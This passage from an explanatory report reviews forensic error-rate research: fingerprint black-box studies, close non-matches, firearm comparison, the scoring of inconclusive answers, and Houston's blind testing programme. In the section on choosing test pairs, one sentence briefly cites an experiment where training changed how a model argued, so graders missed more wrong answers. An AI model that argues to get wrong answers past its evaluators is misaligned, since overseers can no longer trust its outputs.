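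This system comes much closer than the American one to the compulsory quality standards that the 2009 committee wanted. PCAST's warning still applies, however. Accreditation can show that a laboratory follows its procedures, but finding out how often those procedures give the right answer requires testing the examiners.

### What remains undone

Congress never created the National Institute of Forensic Science. The United States has no national requirement that every laboratory be accredited or every examiner certified, and many public laboratories still belong to police forces. PCAST's report did not bind prosecutors or courts, as Amie Ely of the National Association of Attorneys General pointed out at the time, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on which evidence courts should admit.

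Examiners regularly take proficiency tests and mostly pass them. But Koehler points out that these tests serve mainly to satisfy accreditation requirements, and a leading test manufacturer warns against using its results to estimate a discipline's error rate. Houston's laboratory is one of the few that hide test cases in ordinary work.

Federal funding for research has also become less dependable. PCAST had asked for $14 million more for NIST and a $30 million forensic research budget for the FBI. In April 2025, the Justice Department cancelled several hundred grants from its Office of Justice Programs, which includes the National Institute of Justice, a major funder of forensic research. Much of the cancelled money was for other purposes, such as preventing violence and helping victims.

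Researchers also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, argue that validity is a matter of degree. They accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but count only three black-box studies of the kind PCAST wanted. Examiners in those studies did not all follow one standard method, so the results describe a mixture of approaches. Nobody can say how far the published error rate applies to a laboratory that works differently or changes its procedure.

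They contrast this with research on eyewitnesses. Even under recommended procedures, about a third of real eyewitnesses pick someone known to be innocent from a line-up. But psychologists have tested these procedures for decades. Their 2020 recommendations to police cited 145 experimental studies, and they have withdrawn earlier advice when new evidence contradicted it. As a result, they know a good deal about which procedures reduce errors, even though witnesses still make them.

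A court deciding whether to believe one identification will probably care more about the examiner's accuracy than about how well researchers understand the method. But Quigley-McBride and Blackall identify a weakness in a pass-or-fail standard. PCAST approved fingerprints based on two black-box studies and withheld approval from firearms because there was only one, although one more study cannot make an unreliable method reliable. A sliding scale describes the evidence better, but it is less helpful to a judge, who must either admit or exclude the testimony.

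## Error rates of fingerprint examiners

PCAST based its approval of fingerprint comparison mainly on one large experiment. After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee recommended measuring examiners' accuracy, and scientists from the FBI and the research company Noblis did so. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 working examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience.

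Each examiner judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had a print like those found at crime scenes and a usually clearer print of known origin. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different people in 224. The researchers made the pairs from different people difficult by picking similar prints from an FBI database of more than 58 million people.

Examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print in each pair was clear enough to use. If it was, they compared the two prints and reported an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. They had several weeks to finish but could not return to earlier pairs, and no colleague checked their answers, as one might in a laboratory.

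The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs, or about 0.1%. False exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of same-source pairs, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of the participants said they were unaware of having made a false exclusion since their training. More experienced examiners were not clearly more accurate, but exclusions that examiners rated as easier were more likely to be correct. Even so, they rated 13 of the 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious.

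Examiners make fewer false identifications than false exclusions partly because their profession treats a false identification as the more serious mistake. A single discrepancy can justify an exclusion, while an identification requires many features to agree. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* (Bécue and Champod, 2022) reports a similar imbalance in a later test with palm prints, with error rates of 0.7% for false identifications and 9.5% for false exclusions.

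### From six errors to 1 in 306

PCAST wanted jurors to hear a more cautious figure than 0.1%. It left out the 455 inconclusive comparisons, because a fingerprint used against a defendant normally comes with a definite answer. The remaining 3,628 comparisons contained six errors, a rate of 1 in 604. PCAST then calculated the highest true error rate that would produce six or fewer errors 5% of the time. For *n* comparisons, that limit is about 3/*n* with no errors and about 11.8/*n* with six, which here comes to 0.33%, or 1 in 306. Including the inconclusive comparisons changes the limit only slightly, to 1 in 344.

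The calculation assumes that the errors were independent, but they were not entirely so. One examiner made two of the six errors, and another two involved the same crime-scene print paired with different people's prints. Four of the five crime-scene prints that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal, where the ridges often appeared light instead of dark, compared with only 18% of the crime-scene prints in the different-source pairs. PCAST's limit therefore probably understates the true uncertainty.

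PCAST's other figure, 1 in 18, is an upper limit from a study by the Miami-Dade police. Examiners there made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers, but the researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Without those 35, the upper limit falls to 1 in 73. For-Sci-Law (2016), a blog on forensic science and law, called 1 in 18 "incredibly inflated" as a summary of the research. PCAST reported both limits but objected to removing errors after seeing the results.

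The higher figure better estimates how often an unchecked answer is wrong, since a clerical error can also implicate an innocent person, but it is a poor measure of how well examiners tell prints apart. A second examiner should also catch most clerical errors, and there is a little evidence for this. When other examiners checked 15 of the 42 false identifications, 13 of the checks resulted in exclusions and 2 were inconclusive.

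### The same examiners seven months later

About seven months after the 2011 test, 72 of its participants each judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, without being told that they had seen the prints before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions.

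When examiners changed their answers on the second look, most of the changes were to or from inconclusive. Of 265 correct identifications, examiners repeated 236, reached no conclusion on 20 and changed 9 to false exclusions. Of 470 correct exclusions, they changed 44 to inconclusive or unusable and none to a false identification.

One would expect these changes from people who must give a definite answer about borderline evidence. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the disagreement between examiners to individual decision thresholds, the mechanism in Thompson's model. Examiners could partly tell which of their answers were more likely to change. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, and other examiners agreed with 85% of these. For identifications they had rated difficult, the figures were 69% and 55%.

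Examiners repeated their errors less often than their correct answers. When the same examiners looked again at four of the six pairs they had falsely identified, they repeated none of those errors. They also re-examined 226 pairs they had falsely excluded, and excluded 68 of them (30%) again. Four cases are too few to show that false identifications rarely recur, but the result for false exclusions is much firmer.

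### A larger database and one unusual participant

The FBI's database has grown since the first test, from 58 million people in 2009 to about 128 million in 2021, when the researchers chose pairs for a new study. Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022) notes in its instructions to participants that a search of a larger database should find wrong candidates that look more like the crime-scene print.

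Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, report the results for 156 examiners. The researchers assigned each examiner 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs, but did not disclose the mix. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, the crime-scene prints came from 150 fingers of 23 people. The examiners gave 14,224 answers:

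| Answer | Same-source pairs (2,830 answers) | Different-source pairs (11,394 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Part of the drop in false exclusions, from 7.5% in 2011 to 4.2%, arises because the 2011 figure leaves out prints that examiners judged unusable. Calculated in the same way, the new rate is about 5%. The rate of false identifications is about 0.24%, up from an unrounded 0.15% in 2011.

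That apparent rise depends on one participant, who made 13 of the 23 false identifications, according to the podcast episode *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025). That participant wrongly matched roughly one in six of the different-source pairs. The rate for everyone else is about 0.11%. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had led to more false identifications, and suggest that precautions some laboratories take with database searches may be working. The experiment did not compare examiners with and without such precautions, so it can't confirm this.

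One participant raised the average rate considerably, and three such participants would have raised it much further. Finding one such person among 156 examiners is compatible with a true share of up to about 3.5%. A laboratory could not easily recognise such an examiner from a short test. The average participant in 2011 saw only 33 different-source pairs, and by the 3/*n* rule, an examiner who got all of those right could still have a false identification rate of up to about 9%.

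### When a second examiner repeats the error

No two examiners made the same false identification in either the 2011 or the 2025 study. However, other examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions in 2025, and Ulery and colleagues had estimated 19% from the earlier data.

A second opinion helps most when the first examiner made a slip, such as losing their place among the ridges, stopping too early or pressing the wrong button, because a colleague is unlikely to make the same slip on the same pair. It helps less when the prints themselves are misleading. In the 2011 study, most of the pairs that examiners often falsely excluded contained a distorted print, which made the ridges seem to flow in a different pattern. A second examiner sees the same distortion and may make the same mistake, even without knowing what the first one concluded.

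Suppose examiners are wrong about 1% of pairs of prints on average. If every pair misleads 1% of examiners, two independent examiners will both be wrong about 1 pair in 10,000. If instead 5% of pairs mislead a fifth of examiners and the rest mislead nobody, the average error rate is still 1%, but two examiners will both be wrong about 1 pair in 500. Once the first examiner has made an error, the second has a 20% chance of repeating it instead of 1%.

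In general, the chance that two examiners make the same error is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across pairs of prints. The more the errors concentrate on particular pairs, the less a second opinion helps. If more than half of all examiners would misjudge a pair, adding examiners and taking a majority vote makes a wrong verdict more likely.

False exclusions tend to fall on the same pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated that an examiner falsely excluded a same-source pair 19.2% of the time if another examiner had done so, but only 5.5% of the time if the other had not. A blind second examination by another examiner would still have exposed about 81% of false exclusions, whereas examiners who saw the same pairs again themselves avoided repeating 70% of theirs. One reason for the difference is that a minority of examiners make a disproportionate share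 of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who made the error.

Many laboratories do not have a second examiner check exclusions, partly because there are so many. They mostly check identifications, for which the evidence of repeated errors is weakest. This is defensible if false identifications do far more harm than missed ones, but a missed identification can also keep an innocent person in prison. Cole and Schamp (2026), in *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, examined 218 American exonerations in which fingerprints played a part. They counted 12 erroneous identifications and 23 cases in which examiners had failed to name the source of a print later matched to someone. James Blackmon, convicted of murder in 1988, was exonerated in 2019 after examiners matched a print from the scene to another man. The study's counts come from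 known miscarriages of justice, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and not all of the 23 cases involved a false exclusion.

### How far to trust the absence of repeated matches

The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that the error rates of two examiners could be multiplied. If each had an error rate of 1 in 604, both would wrongly match the same pair of prints about once in 365,000 comparisons. PCAST rejected the calculation because difficult prints may mislead both examiners, and said that only experiments could establish the error rate when a second examiner verifies a match.

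The 2011 data cannot settle whether some pairs are more likely than others to mislead examiners. Other examiners who compared the six pairs that produced a false identification gave 116 exclusions, 27 inconclusive answers and no further identifications. False identifications were so rare that a repeat would have been unlikely by chance alone. Even if those six pairs were ten times as likely as the average pair to mislead another examiner, there would be about a 12% chance of no repeats in 143 answers.

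The 2025 study is more informative because each different-source pair received about 75 answers. A pair that misleads one examiner in twenty would have had about a 90% chance of misleading at least two. No pair misled more than one examiner, so the study probably contained few such pairs, if any. Blind verification should therefore work very well against false identifications on prints like those in the study. The examiners in the Mayfield case faced a pair much harder to tell apart, and they knew their colleagues' conclusions.

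### Prints chosen because they look alike

A "close non-match" is a pair of prints from different people that are similar enough to mislead an examiner. In *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (Duke Law, 2020), Jonathan Koehler, a critic of forensic science, and Shiquan Liu studied a compulsory proficiency test that included two such pairs. Examiners at 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took part. On one pair, 17 of 107 answers were false identifications (15.9%, 95% interval 9.5% to 24.2%). On the other, 27 of 96 were (28.1%, 95% interval 19.4% to 38.2%).

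*Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier experiments in which examiners wrongly matched the first of these pairs, 11 of 124 in one and then 3 of 29 in the other. Across all three groups, there were 31 false identifications in 260 answers, or 12%. Different examiners repeatedly made the same false identification on this pair, which never happened with any pair in the FBI's studies.

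Independent checking protects much less against pairs of prints that many agencies wrongly match. If 28% of agencies wrongly match a pair, the chance that two agencies working separately will both do so is about 1 in 13. The Justice Department's multiplication would put the chance at 1 in 365,000, because it uses an average error rate for a pair that is wrongly matched far more often than average.

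Koehler and Liu's figures come from two pairs of prints that test designers chose for their difficulty, so they are not error rates for ordinary casework. Chinese agencies may also apply different thresholds from American ones. An earlier experiment with 158 experts and five close non-matches from a database search produced a much lower rate, 17 false identifications in 711 definite answers (2.4%). That is still about 14 times the rate PCAST calculated from the 2011 study. Some close non-matches are evidently much more misleading than others.

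It is also unclear how often examiners encounter close non-matches. Bécue and Champod describe an experiment in which researchers searched a database of nearly 7 million people for 245 simulated crime-scene prints. About 15% of the searches returned a close non-match among the first 100 candidates. The figure could be lower for a mixture of ordinary prints, because all the simulated prints showed the delta, a triangular meeting point of ridges, and the specialists who worked with Eldridge and colleagues consider deltas especially likely to produce close non-matches.

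### How the choice of pairs sets the error rate

A small number of close non-matches can determine a study's result. Suppose a close non-match misleads 20% of examiners and any other different-source pair misleads 0.1%. If 1% of the different-source pairs in a test are close non-matches, the overall rate of false identifications is about 0.3%. If 10% are, it is about 2.1%, even though the examiners are equally skilled and only the choice of pairs has changed. Similarly, the graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed many more wrong answers after training changed how the model argued for those answers.

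A test can also be too easy. Bécue and Champod report that three American public defenders, who are lawyers rather than fingerprint examiners, took a commercial proficiency test and made no false identifications. Three people are too few to generalize from, but if lawyers can avoid false identifications on a test, it is a poor measure of an examiner's ability to resist a misleading match.

The proportion of same-source pairs also affects error rates. Bécue and Champod cite research in which both experts and novices were more likely to call different people's prints a match when different-source pairs were rare. These pairs made up about a third of the average examiner's test in 2011 and four-fifths in 2025, so the two studies may have encouraged different habits. A laboratory that mostly compares prints with those of suspects the police have already identified will see yet another mix.

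An overall error rate is therefore of limited use to a court considering one difficult print. PCAST recommended that future studies report separate error rates for prints of different quality, preferably measured by software. Researchers also need pairs of prints from different sources that vary in how similar they look, because a fairly clear print can still resemble the wrong person's.

Pairs of similar prints from different people are hard to collect. Examiners occasionally share examples from casework, but nobody knows for certain who left those prints. Eldridge and colleagues therefore built a library of prints from known volunteers. Ten experts chose areas of skin that seemed likely to resemble someone else's, and the volunteers left prints of those areas on various surfaces. Police laboratories in several countries then searched their databases for the closest prints from other people.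 The library holds about 5,500 crime-scene-style prints from 100 volunteers and roughly 3,000 sets of similar prints from other people. Testers can use it to raise the difficulty in steps and find the point at which examiners begin to make false identifications.

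## Firearm comparison and the dispute over inconclusive answers

Excluding inconclusive answers barely changed the error rate PCAST calculated for fingerprint examiners. But firearms examiners give inconclusive answers far more often when two marks come from different sources. They can appear to fail on about 1% of those comparisons or on half of them, depending on how researchers score the inconclusive answers. The same problem arises in any test that lets a reviewer answer "unsure".

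### What examiners compare

A gun marks the ammunition it fires. The spiral grooves inside the barrel, called rifling, scratch the bullet. The firing pin and the breech face (the metal surface behind the cartridge) leave impressions on the cartridge case. Examiners view two bullets or two cartridge cases side by side under a comparison microscope.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Examiners start with features that a whole group of guns shares by design, such as calibre and the direction in which the grooves twist. A clear difference in these features rules out a common source. If they agree, examiners compare finer marks left by accidental irregularities in the metal.

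Guns made one after another with the same tool can share some of these finer marks, which an examiner may mistake for the marks of a single gun. The profession's guidelines allow an identification when two sets of marks agree more closely than marks from different tools are known to do. They set no minimum number of matching features, so examiners must judge for themselves how much agreement is enough.

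### The FBI and Ames Laboratory study

After PCAST found only one suitable black-box study of firearm comparison, the FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory ran a broader one. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the results for 173 volunteers from 41 states, who had a median of nine years' experience. The volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases, each between an item of unknown origin and two items from a single known gun.

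The researchers made the task difficult by using steel ammunition, which takes marks less well than brass, and mostly guns whose barrels and slides the factory had made consecutively or nearly so. Examiners compared only items from guns of the same make and model. About a third of the comparisons were true matches. Examiners knew they were taking part in a study, and no colleague checked their work.

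Leaving out the few items that examiners judged unsuitable or did not score properly, they answered as follows:

| Items compared | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 76.6% | 20.5% | 2.9% (false) |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% (false) | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 74.4% | 23.9% | 1.8% (false) |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% (false) | 50.6% | 48.5% |

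Monson and colleagues estimate a false identification rate of 0.66% for bullets (95% interval 0.31% to 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.55% to 1.57%). They estimate a false exclusion rate of 2.87% for bullets (1.89% to 4.26%) and 1.87% for cartridge cases (1.16% to 2.99%). Some of these estimates differ slightly from the raw percentages because the statistical model includes a separate error rate for each examiner.

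The results support that assumption. About 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. Thirteen examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and six of those thirteen made 33. Ten examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and the worst of them wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets. The average therefore overstates the error rate of most examiners and greatly understates that of a few. Neither experience nor type of training predicted who would make errors.

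### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs from different guns, wrongly matches 1, excludes 49 and calls 50 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% of all pairs, 2% of definite answers, or 51% if inconclusive answers count as errors. In the FBI study, the corresponding rates for cartridge cases were 0.9%, 1.9% and 51%.

Monson and colleagues calculate the error rate by dividing errors by all comparisons, including inconclusive ones. They argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about where a mark came from, so the answer cannot be false. Dirt, corrosion or damage may leave too little to compare, and an examiner who admits this avoids a guess that could help convict the wrong person.

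That is a good defence of an individual answer, but not counting inconclusive answers as errors makes the error rate a poor measure of skill. The Texas commission cites an example from *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), in which one method always answers "inconclusive" and another always gives the right definite answer. Both have an error rate of zero. In Thompson's model, an examiner who moves the thresholds for identification and exclusion further apart makes fewer errors and gives more inconclusive answers, but becomes no better at telling marks apart. People who know they are being tested have an obvious reason to do this.

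Calculating the error rate from definite answers alone seems to suit a court that has just heard an identification, and PCAST preferred this method for fingerprints. But it lets examiners lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" on the hardest pairs, and it can produce absurd results. Some laboratories do not let examiners exclude a gun on the basis of fine marks alone. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, looked separately at participants in the FBI study who never made such exclusions. Every definite answer these examiners gave about bullets from different guns was a false identification, so their error rate by this method was 100%, although false identifications made up 0.4% of all their answers about such bullets.

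Counting every inconclusive answer as an error treats it as a failure to answer. This has some merit, because a method that leaves half of its comparisons undecided is less useful than an error rate of 1% suggests. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating error rates twice, as the US Food and Drug Administration advises for unclear results in medical tests. The first calculation counts every inconclusive answer as an identification, and the second counts them all as exclusions. For cartridge cases in the FBI study, this gives a false identification rate between 0.92% and 51.4% and a false exclusion rate between 1.76% and 25.6%.

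The upper figure, 51%, counts inconclusive answers as errors. An inconclusive answer leaves the suspect's gun as a possibility, which is much less harmful than a false identification. A juror who thought examiners had implicated the wrong gun in 51% of comparisons would be badly misled.

An inconclusive answer can still do harm. Luby and Kadane cite a warning that prosecutors may use it as evidence of guilt. In the FBI study, examiners gave inconclusive answers about three times as often for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun, which suggests that such an answer is weak evidence that the suspect's gun did not fire the bullet. An identification was about 110 times as likely when the bullets came from the same gun as when they came from different guns. Both ratios can be calculated from the table of answers, but not from a single error rate.

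### Difficult bullets or cautious examiners

It might be fairer to count an inconclusive answer against examiners only when they, rather than the marks, are the cause. Luby and Kadane suggest a way to estimate this. For example, suppose eight examiners each judge the same four pairs, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave only inconclusive answers and the other six gave none, the cause is the examiners. If all eight were inconclusive on the same pair and definite on the rest, the cause is that pair.

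Real results fall between these extremes. Luby and Kadane therefore calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between pairs. They attribute this fraction of the inconclusive answers to the examiners:

examiner variance / (examiner variance + pair variance)

In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint test, the fraction was 15.5% for prints from different sources. For bullets from different guns, it was 74% among examiners who sometimes excluded a gun on fine marks alone. A fuller model, which accounts for examiners seeing different pairs, gives 20% for prints and 87% for bullets. If that fraction of inconclusive answers counts as failures, examiners failed on about 4% of the fingerprint pairs and 51% of the bullet pairs. Their false identification rates were 0.1% for prints and 0.8% for bullets.

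The contrast with fingerprints may exaggerate the examiners' role. The firearms researchers used a few gun models and one brand of ammunition, so their pairs probably varied less in difficulty than the fingerprints did. Less variation between pairs raises the fraction that the formula attributes to examiners, as Luby and Kadane acknowledge.

However, a later stage of the FBI study also suggests that the bullets explain only part of the pattern. The Texas commission reports that, for bullets from different guns, a second examiner excluded a match 39% of the time when the first had done so and 32% of the time when the first had answered "inconclusive". The first answer was therefore a poor guide to the second, and whether a non-matching bullet led to an exclusion seems to have depended heavily on who examined it, or on chance.

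### Volunteers and unanswered items

Even if researchers agreed on how to score inconclusive answers, the participants might not be typical examiners. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, point out that examiners choose whether to join these studies, and that people who volunteer often differ from people who don't. They looked up 60 firearms experts in a database of court materials. Only 38% were both public employees and current members of the main professional association, two of the entry requirements they list for the FBI study.

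Monson and colleagues contradict part of this. They say they did not require membership, and 18 participants reported working in unaccredited laboratories, though Khan and Carriquiry thought the study had excluded such laboratories. Monson and colleagues also see no evidence that volunteers are better than examiners who do not volunteer. But they have not shown that volunteers are typical, and a random sample would be hard to draw because nobody has a full list of examiners.

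Missing answers are another possible source of bias. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest in the FBI study, 83 never took part. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the participants left about 35% of their assigned items unanswered across all stages of the study. If examiners tend to skip the pairs they would get wrong, the published error rate will be too low.

Khan and Carriquiry used a simulation to show how large this effect could be. They gave 173 simulated examiners 20 bullet comparisons each and removed about 18% of the answers. In one version, the remaining answers had a false identification rate of 0.7%, as in the real study, while the rate for the full set was 3.6%. To produce that gap, the examiners had to skip 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong.

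The real examiners did not behave like this. In some of the data that the FBI team released, Khan and Carriquiry found that each examiner had answered either all of the items or half of them. Everyone who made a false identification had answered all of them. This looks more like examiners dropping out partway than avoiding hard pairs. Monson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between those who dropped out and those who finished, but there were so few errors that they could have detected only a large difference.

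Khan and Carriquiry's *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023) reanalysed a palm-print study with a model that allows for missing answers. They found that the true error rate, reported as 0.4%, could be at least 8.4%, or more than 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing. The size of this correction cannot be carried over from palm prints to firearms.

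### Whether every study is invalid

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearm comparison and concluded that none could establish whether the method is valid. They object to how the studies scored inconclusive answers, to their unrepresentative samples and, except in some small studies, to how they handled missing data. They add that no research team calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, and that none allowed for differences between individual guns when estimating uncertainty.

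Failing to allow for differences between guns has the largest effect on the published intervals. The FBI study included 27 Beretta pistols of one model. Examiners correctly excluded between 26% and 86% of non-matching cartridge cases, depending on which pistol had fired them. Thousands of comparisons involving a few dozen guns therefore provide less information about guns in general than thousands of independent comparisons would. When Cuellar and colleagues account for this, the upper limit of the 95% interval for false identifications of cartridge cases rises from the published 1.57% to at least 18%.

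The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule helps explain why the limit is so high. The cartridge cases came from 10 pistols of one model and 27 of another, which can form only 18 same-model pairs without using any gun twice. Even with no errors on 18 independent pairs, the true error rate could be as high as 15% to 18%, depending on how strict a limit one chooses.

But nobody has estimated the error rate to be as high as 18%, even though the data cannot rule it out. For the rate to be that high, examiners would have to err much more often on many pairs of guns outside the study than on the pairs in it. The bullet results give some reason to doubt this, because when second examiners looked at bullets that someone had falsely identified, none repeated the error.

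Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, reply that a study with one of these flaws can still contribute to a larger body of evidence. For example, a study with too few guns could be useful alongside another that tests many guns but fewer examiners. However, Chin and colleagues agree that the research as a whole has to avoid the flaws and does not appear to have done so.

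Practitioners also argue that the test was harder than ordinary work. Monson and colleagues suggest that the error rates they measured may be an upper limit for casework, because they used difficult material and did not let a second examiner check the answers. The material was difficult in some respects, but Cuellar and colleagues found no study that reported testing damaged or corroded guns. The FBI study is good evidence that its volunteers rarely made false identifications with the guns and ammunition they were given, but much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar gun or an examiner who would not have volunteered.

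### Why practitioners advise against a single rate

The Bullet Black Box Study, which NIST and Noblis published in 2024, looked at what makes bullets hard to compare. Forty-nine practising examiners made 3,156 comparisons, some involving damaged bullets or different types of ammunition. They sometimes compared two bullets of unknown origin, as examiners do when the police have not recovered a gun.

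NIST and Noblis then asked a panel of 17 specialists, 12 of them firearms examiners, what the results meant for casework. In the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), the panel unanimously advised against quoting rates from the study without specifying the gun, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets. Anyone quoting a rate should also say whether it covers all items, only those the examiner considered usable, or only definite answers.

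Each of these conditions had a large effect. Glock 17 pistols with polygonal rifling, which has rounded edges, led to far more inconclusive answers than guns with conventional rifling, and damaged bullets also led to more. Examiners almost always excluded bullets of different calibres, and every false identification involved bullets with the same calibre and the same number and width of grooves. Nearly all the false exclusions involved two types of ammunition fired from the same gun. An overall rate therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind the researchers included, just as the share of close non-matches affects the result of a fingerprint test.

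The error rate also depends on which examiners take part. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications. Most examiners who made no errors gave more inconclusive answers and fewer correct definite answers than average, so their lack of errors partly reflected caution. The working group regards an unusually high rate of inconclusive answers as a concern in its own right.

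Even so, the group does not consider these inconclusive answers errors. If one examiner declares an identification and another says there is too little evidence, they disagree about how much evidence is enough, and the group thinks calling either of them wrong is too simple. Examiners contradicted each other outright, with one declaring an identification and another an exclusion, less than 1% of the time.

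This argument is reasonable for borderline marks but less convincing when an examiner habitually declines to decide. Eighteen participants never excluded a match between bullets from guns of the same make and model, although their laboratories allowed such exclusions. Their inconclusive answers may reflect a personal rule more than the bullets themselves.

The group's advice leaves courts without an error rate for the case before them. The study was large enough to show which conditions matter, but too small to give a precise error rate for any particular combination of gun and ammunition. Researchers would need many more comparisons of each combination to calculate one.

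### Full tables instead of one rate

The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits crime laboratories in the state, wants firearms examiners to stop using error rates from black-box studies to measure accuracy in a particular case. Following Swofford and colleagues, it recommends that each laboratory report two tables based on its own method.

The results table from the FBI study shows how often examiners answered "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion" when the items came from the same gun and when they came from different guns. Readers can use it to calculate whichever error rate they prefer and to see how much evidence an inconclusive answer provides.

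The other table shows how often two examiners gave the same answer about the same items. This matters because the laboratory's overall results may be a poor guide to an individual examiner's performance if its staff apply the method differently. Laboratories can compile this table from casework because measuring agreement does not require knowing the right answer.

Even a full table can mislead if it combines easy and difficult items. In a commercial proficiency test reported by the commission, participants compared a suspect's pistol with four bullets that it had not fired. Three came from another gun of the same brand, and 19% of the answers about them were false identifications, compared with 0.4% for the fourth bullet, which came from a different brand. The average over the four bullets would be about 14%, which describes neither task well. Separate tables for each type of comparison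 would avoid this, but they require more test items.

The 18 Texas participants made no false identifications in that test, but the commission cautions that the group was small. Four bullets also cover very little of the range examiners see in casework, and people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Houston's laboratory has gathered more realistic results by hiding test items among its ordinary cases.

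## Blind tests hidden in ordinary casework in Houston

In a blind test, the examiner believes the test item is a real case and has no reason to treat it differently. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 comparison in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on samples they knew were tests.

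Their employer, the Houston Forensic Science Center, works mainly for the city's police but has been independent of them since its founding in 2014. It grew out of what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls a "notorious public failure of justice". In September 2015, the center began hiding mock cases among the real ones in its toxicology section. It added firearms that December and four more sections by the end of 2017.

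### Building a case that never happened

A quality division, separate from the sections that do casework, runs the programme. Its staff invent a suspect using an online name generator, choose a Houston address, and reserve a real police case number. The number has to be recent because the police issue case numbers in sequence. The staff package the evidence as the police would, deliver it to the police property room, and request an analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to take part. They tell the officer about the request in case an examiner calls with questions.

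For firearms tests, the section's manager fires guns the police were about to destroy, staff members' own guns, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection. If a case involves more than one gun, the staff mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen or note their distinguishing features. Examiners don't see the ink, but the quality division can use it afterwards to work out which gun fired each item, however the examiner numbered the items.

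Bullets fired into a water tank come out cleaner than bullets that have passed through a person or hit a wall. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the staff have therefore fired into other materials, including a cow's liver.

An examiner who could phone the investigating officer or read the police file would soon discover that a test case involved no real crime. Since late 2015, case managers have handled most contact between the police and examiners, which helps hide the tests and also keeps irrelevant information from examiners. Toxicology analysts could once read the whole police file, but now they receive a barcoded tube and learn only the type of offence.

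The laboratory aims for mock cases to make up about 5% of each section's monthly output. In the firearms section, where it adopted the target in mid-2018, that means one mock case a month.

### A gift card for spotting the test

Examiners know the programme exists and try to spot the tests. Anyone who correctly reports a test receives a $10 coffee-shop gift card from the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test owes him a dollar. Examiners must explain what gave the test away before they can claim the card, so that the quality division can fix the flaw.

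By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 blind tests and recognised 51 of them (6%) as tests. They recognised 3 of the 25 firearms tests and 31 of the 284 drug tests, but only 1 of the 107 fingerprint comparisons. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so staff in the quality division began writing with their non-dominant hands. One firearms examiner recognised a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Another analyst recognised a test because the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would normally hold one.

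Without a reward, analysts might not report their suspicions, and the laboratory would count recognised tests as blind. But Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, and people looking out for tests may also treat some real cases differently. The 6% figure covers only the tests that analysts reported, so they could have recognised more.

### Fifty-one firearms cases without an error

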